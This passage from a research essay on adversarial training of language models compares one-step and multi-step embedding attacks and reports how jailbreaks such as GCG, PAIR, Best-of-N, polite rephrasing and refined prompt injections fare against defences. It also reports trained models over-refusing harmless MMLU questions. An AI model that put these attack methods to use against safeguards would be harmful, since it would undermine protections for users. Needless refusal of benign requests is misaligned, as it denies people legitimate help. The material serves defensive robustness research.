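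The timing of the collapse varies a lot. In the run by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, it came around epoch 13, or about 5,100 updates. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) tracked the difference between a network's outputs under one-step and multi-step attacks. The difference began to grow rapidly around epoch 30 in one setting and epoch 180 in another, which would be about 12,000 and 70,000 updates. Vivek and Babu saw a warning sign after about 2,000 updates in a small network trained on handwritten digits, which is still more than five times the length of the CAPO run.

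The number of updates may be the wrong basis for comparison. The CAPO run went through its harmful requests 20 times, almost exactly as many passes as the image classifier made through its data before collapsing. If a model has to see the same examples repeatedly to adapt to the attack, CAPO had a similar opportunity to do so. But CAPO saw far fewer attacked examples, about 23,000 compared with 950,000 images, so it had less opportunity if that number matters. The optimisers and learning rates also differ, so one update can change each model by a very different amount.

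No experiment shows which of these counts is relevant. The short runs are some reassurance about the models researchers have already trained, but they provide little evidence about models trained with one-step attacks for thousands of updates.

### Whether the robustness extends to real prompts

A model that resists every embedding change within the training budget could still fail on a jailbreak. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between embedding-attack and GCG losses, but this is only weak evidence that the robustness carries over, because with just four models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to almost 1.

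Because all four were Gemma models trained with CAPO, the correlation suggests that stronger CAPO training lowers both losses. It doesn't show that a low embedding loss predicts robustness in other models, for other training methods or against jailbreaks unlike GCG. Fu and Wang's theory also doesn't settle whether one step is enough, because their proof concerns training against a loss at least as large as the worst case, and a one-step attack may produce a much smaller loss.

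Hu and colleagues found a large gap between GCG and other attacks. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write natural-sounding prompts that fit a harmful answer. They then tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. The last column counts a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded:

| Training | GCG | Generated prompts | Any attack |
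|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent attacks | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8% | 32% | 36% |

This version of CAT failed on 88% of the requests even though it had no fixed embedding budget, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped much. Someone who saw only the GCG results would think CAT had nearly solved the problem.

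The models in the last two rows were trained on prompts from the same generator used to test them, so their results against generated prompts are less impressive than they look. The results still show that the two kinds of training protect against different attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, had an 88% success rate against the model trained only on generated prompts. Adding embedding attacks to the training reduced that to zero.

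*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on 40 requests. GCG succeeded on 5% of the requests against a released version of Zephyr trained with CAT, but at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 70%. For R2D2, which trains on GCG itself, the figures were 0% and 77.5%.

Xhonneux and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as polite questions, without adding an attack. The R2D2 model complied with 12.5% of them, although GCG had never succeeded against it. They noticed that the model often refused commands such as "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. It had apparently learned to react to the style of its training requests as well as to their content.

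These failures occurred in models trained with multi-step or text-based attacks, so they are not evidence of catastrophic overfitting and would probably affect one-step models as well.

### Weak tests

The test set of 40 requests is too small to distinguish models with similar success rates. For the one-step CAPO model, 3 successes out of 40 are consistent with a true success rate from 2% to 20%. For the ten-step model, 7 successes give a range from 7% to 33%. If the true rates were 7.5% and 17.5%, an experiment would need about 170 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

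The way researchers run an attack can matter even more. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds 10% of the time against Zephyr trained with CAT and 60% against R2D2. *MixAT* reports 42.5% and 7.5%, which reverses the ranking of the two models. PAIR's results depend on which model rewrites the requests and which judge scores the answers.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that a defence that changes a model's internal representations lost all its apparent robustness against a better-tuned embedding attack.

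Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested the same defence on Gemma 2 9B. The defence cut the success rate of a token attack from 57.1% on the original model to 22.2%, but cut that of an embedding attack only from 95.3% to 93.7%.

They treat the embedding attack as an upper limit on what token attacks could achieve. The 93.7% means that the defence hadn't removed the harmful behaviour, and that a better token attack might succeed where this one failed. But text jailbreaks may not exist for all those requests, because an attacker who can choose any embeddings has many more options than one who can only type text.

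Fixed attacks are even weaker tests of robustness. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a defence trained on fixed prompt injections, on the model Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed injections succeeded 2.2% of the time in simulated office and travel tasks, but an attacker who could refine an injection up to 800 times succeeded on 78.8% of a smaller set of tasks. Against their own defence, which trains on injections already improved by a search, the success rates were 0.0% and 8.8%, respectively.

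Even a strong test leaves doubt about whether a language model is robust to text attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that it is unclear how anyone could check that a model resists all jailbreaks, because finding the worst prompt is a hard search problem. Testing for catastrophic overfitting is easier because the attacker can change embeddings smoothly within a fixed budget, so gradient search works much as it does on images.

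### A test plan for one-step training

A developer should train three versions of the same model on the same data, with one-step attacks, with ten-step attacks and with no attacks. Each version needs at least three random seeds, because collapses in image classifiers often depend on the seed. The tests can then go in this order, starting with the one that most directly reveals a collapse:

1. Measure loss against the number of attack steps. Attack the embeddings within the training budget, using 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 200 steps. Record the loss on the harmful answer and how often the model actually gives a harmful answer, on at least 200 requests that training didn't use.
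2. Vary the step size and the starting point. Try single steps at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the full length, and run the longer attacks with several step sizes from both zero and random starts. Also try perturbations computed on the ten-step model. If they work better than those computed on the one-step model itself, its gradients are probably misleading.
3. Repeat the one-step and many-step attacks on checkpoints throughout training. For a run like CAPO's, a checkpoint every 20 updates would be reasonable. Then continue training to about 10,000 updates, since a short run can't show that a long one is safe.
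4. Run token attacks that played no part in training. These should include GCG, PAIR and natural rewrites such as translations. Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds, and check a sample of the answers by hand.
5. Count refusals of harmless requests, using the chat template. Include commands in the same style as the harmful requests. Then add perturbations like the training attack's to the harmless requests. If the model answers the originals but refuses the perturbed versions, it may have learned to recognise the attack.

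Testing a checkpoint with a 20-step attack on 50 requests takes 2,000 passes, about 1.4% of the total for a one-step CAPO run. Testing all 18 checkpoints would add about a quarter to that total, but one-step training would still need far fewer passes than ten-step training.

The last test could miss many refusals because it didn't use the chat template. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, their Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, the R2D2 model refused 308, and the original Zephyr refused none.

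Different results would point to different problems:

| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| One-step embedding attacks fail, but many-step attacks with the same budget succeed about as often as on the model trained without attacks | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Both embedding attacks fail, but token attacks succeed | Training doesn't cover real prompts |
| An attack fails until the tester changes its settings | The original test was too weak |
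| All attacks fail, but the model also refuses many harmless requests | Excessive refusal |

Many-step attacks normally do slightly better than one-step attacks, even against a robust model. The clearest evidence of a collapse would be a sudden jump between checkpoints in the success rate of many-step attacks, while that of one-step attacks stays flat or falls. If the model trained with ten attack steps shows no such jump on the same data, training with a single step is the likely cause of the collapse.
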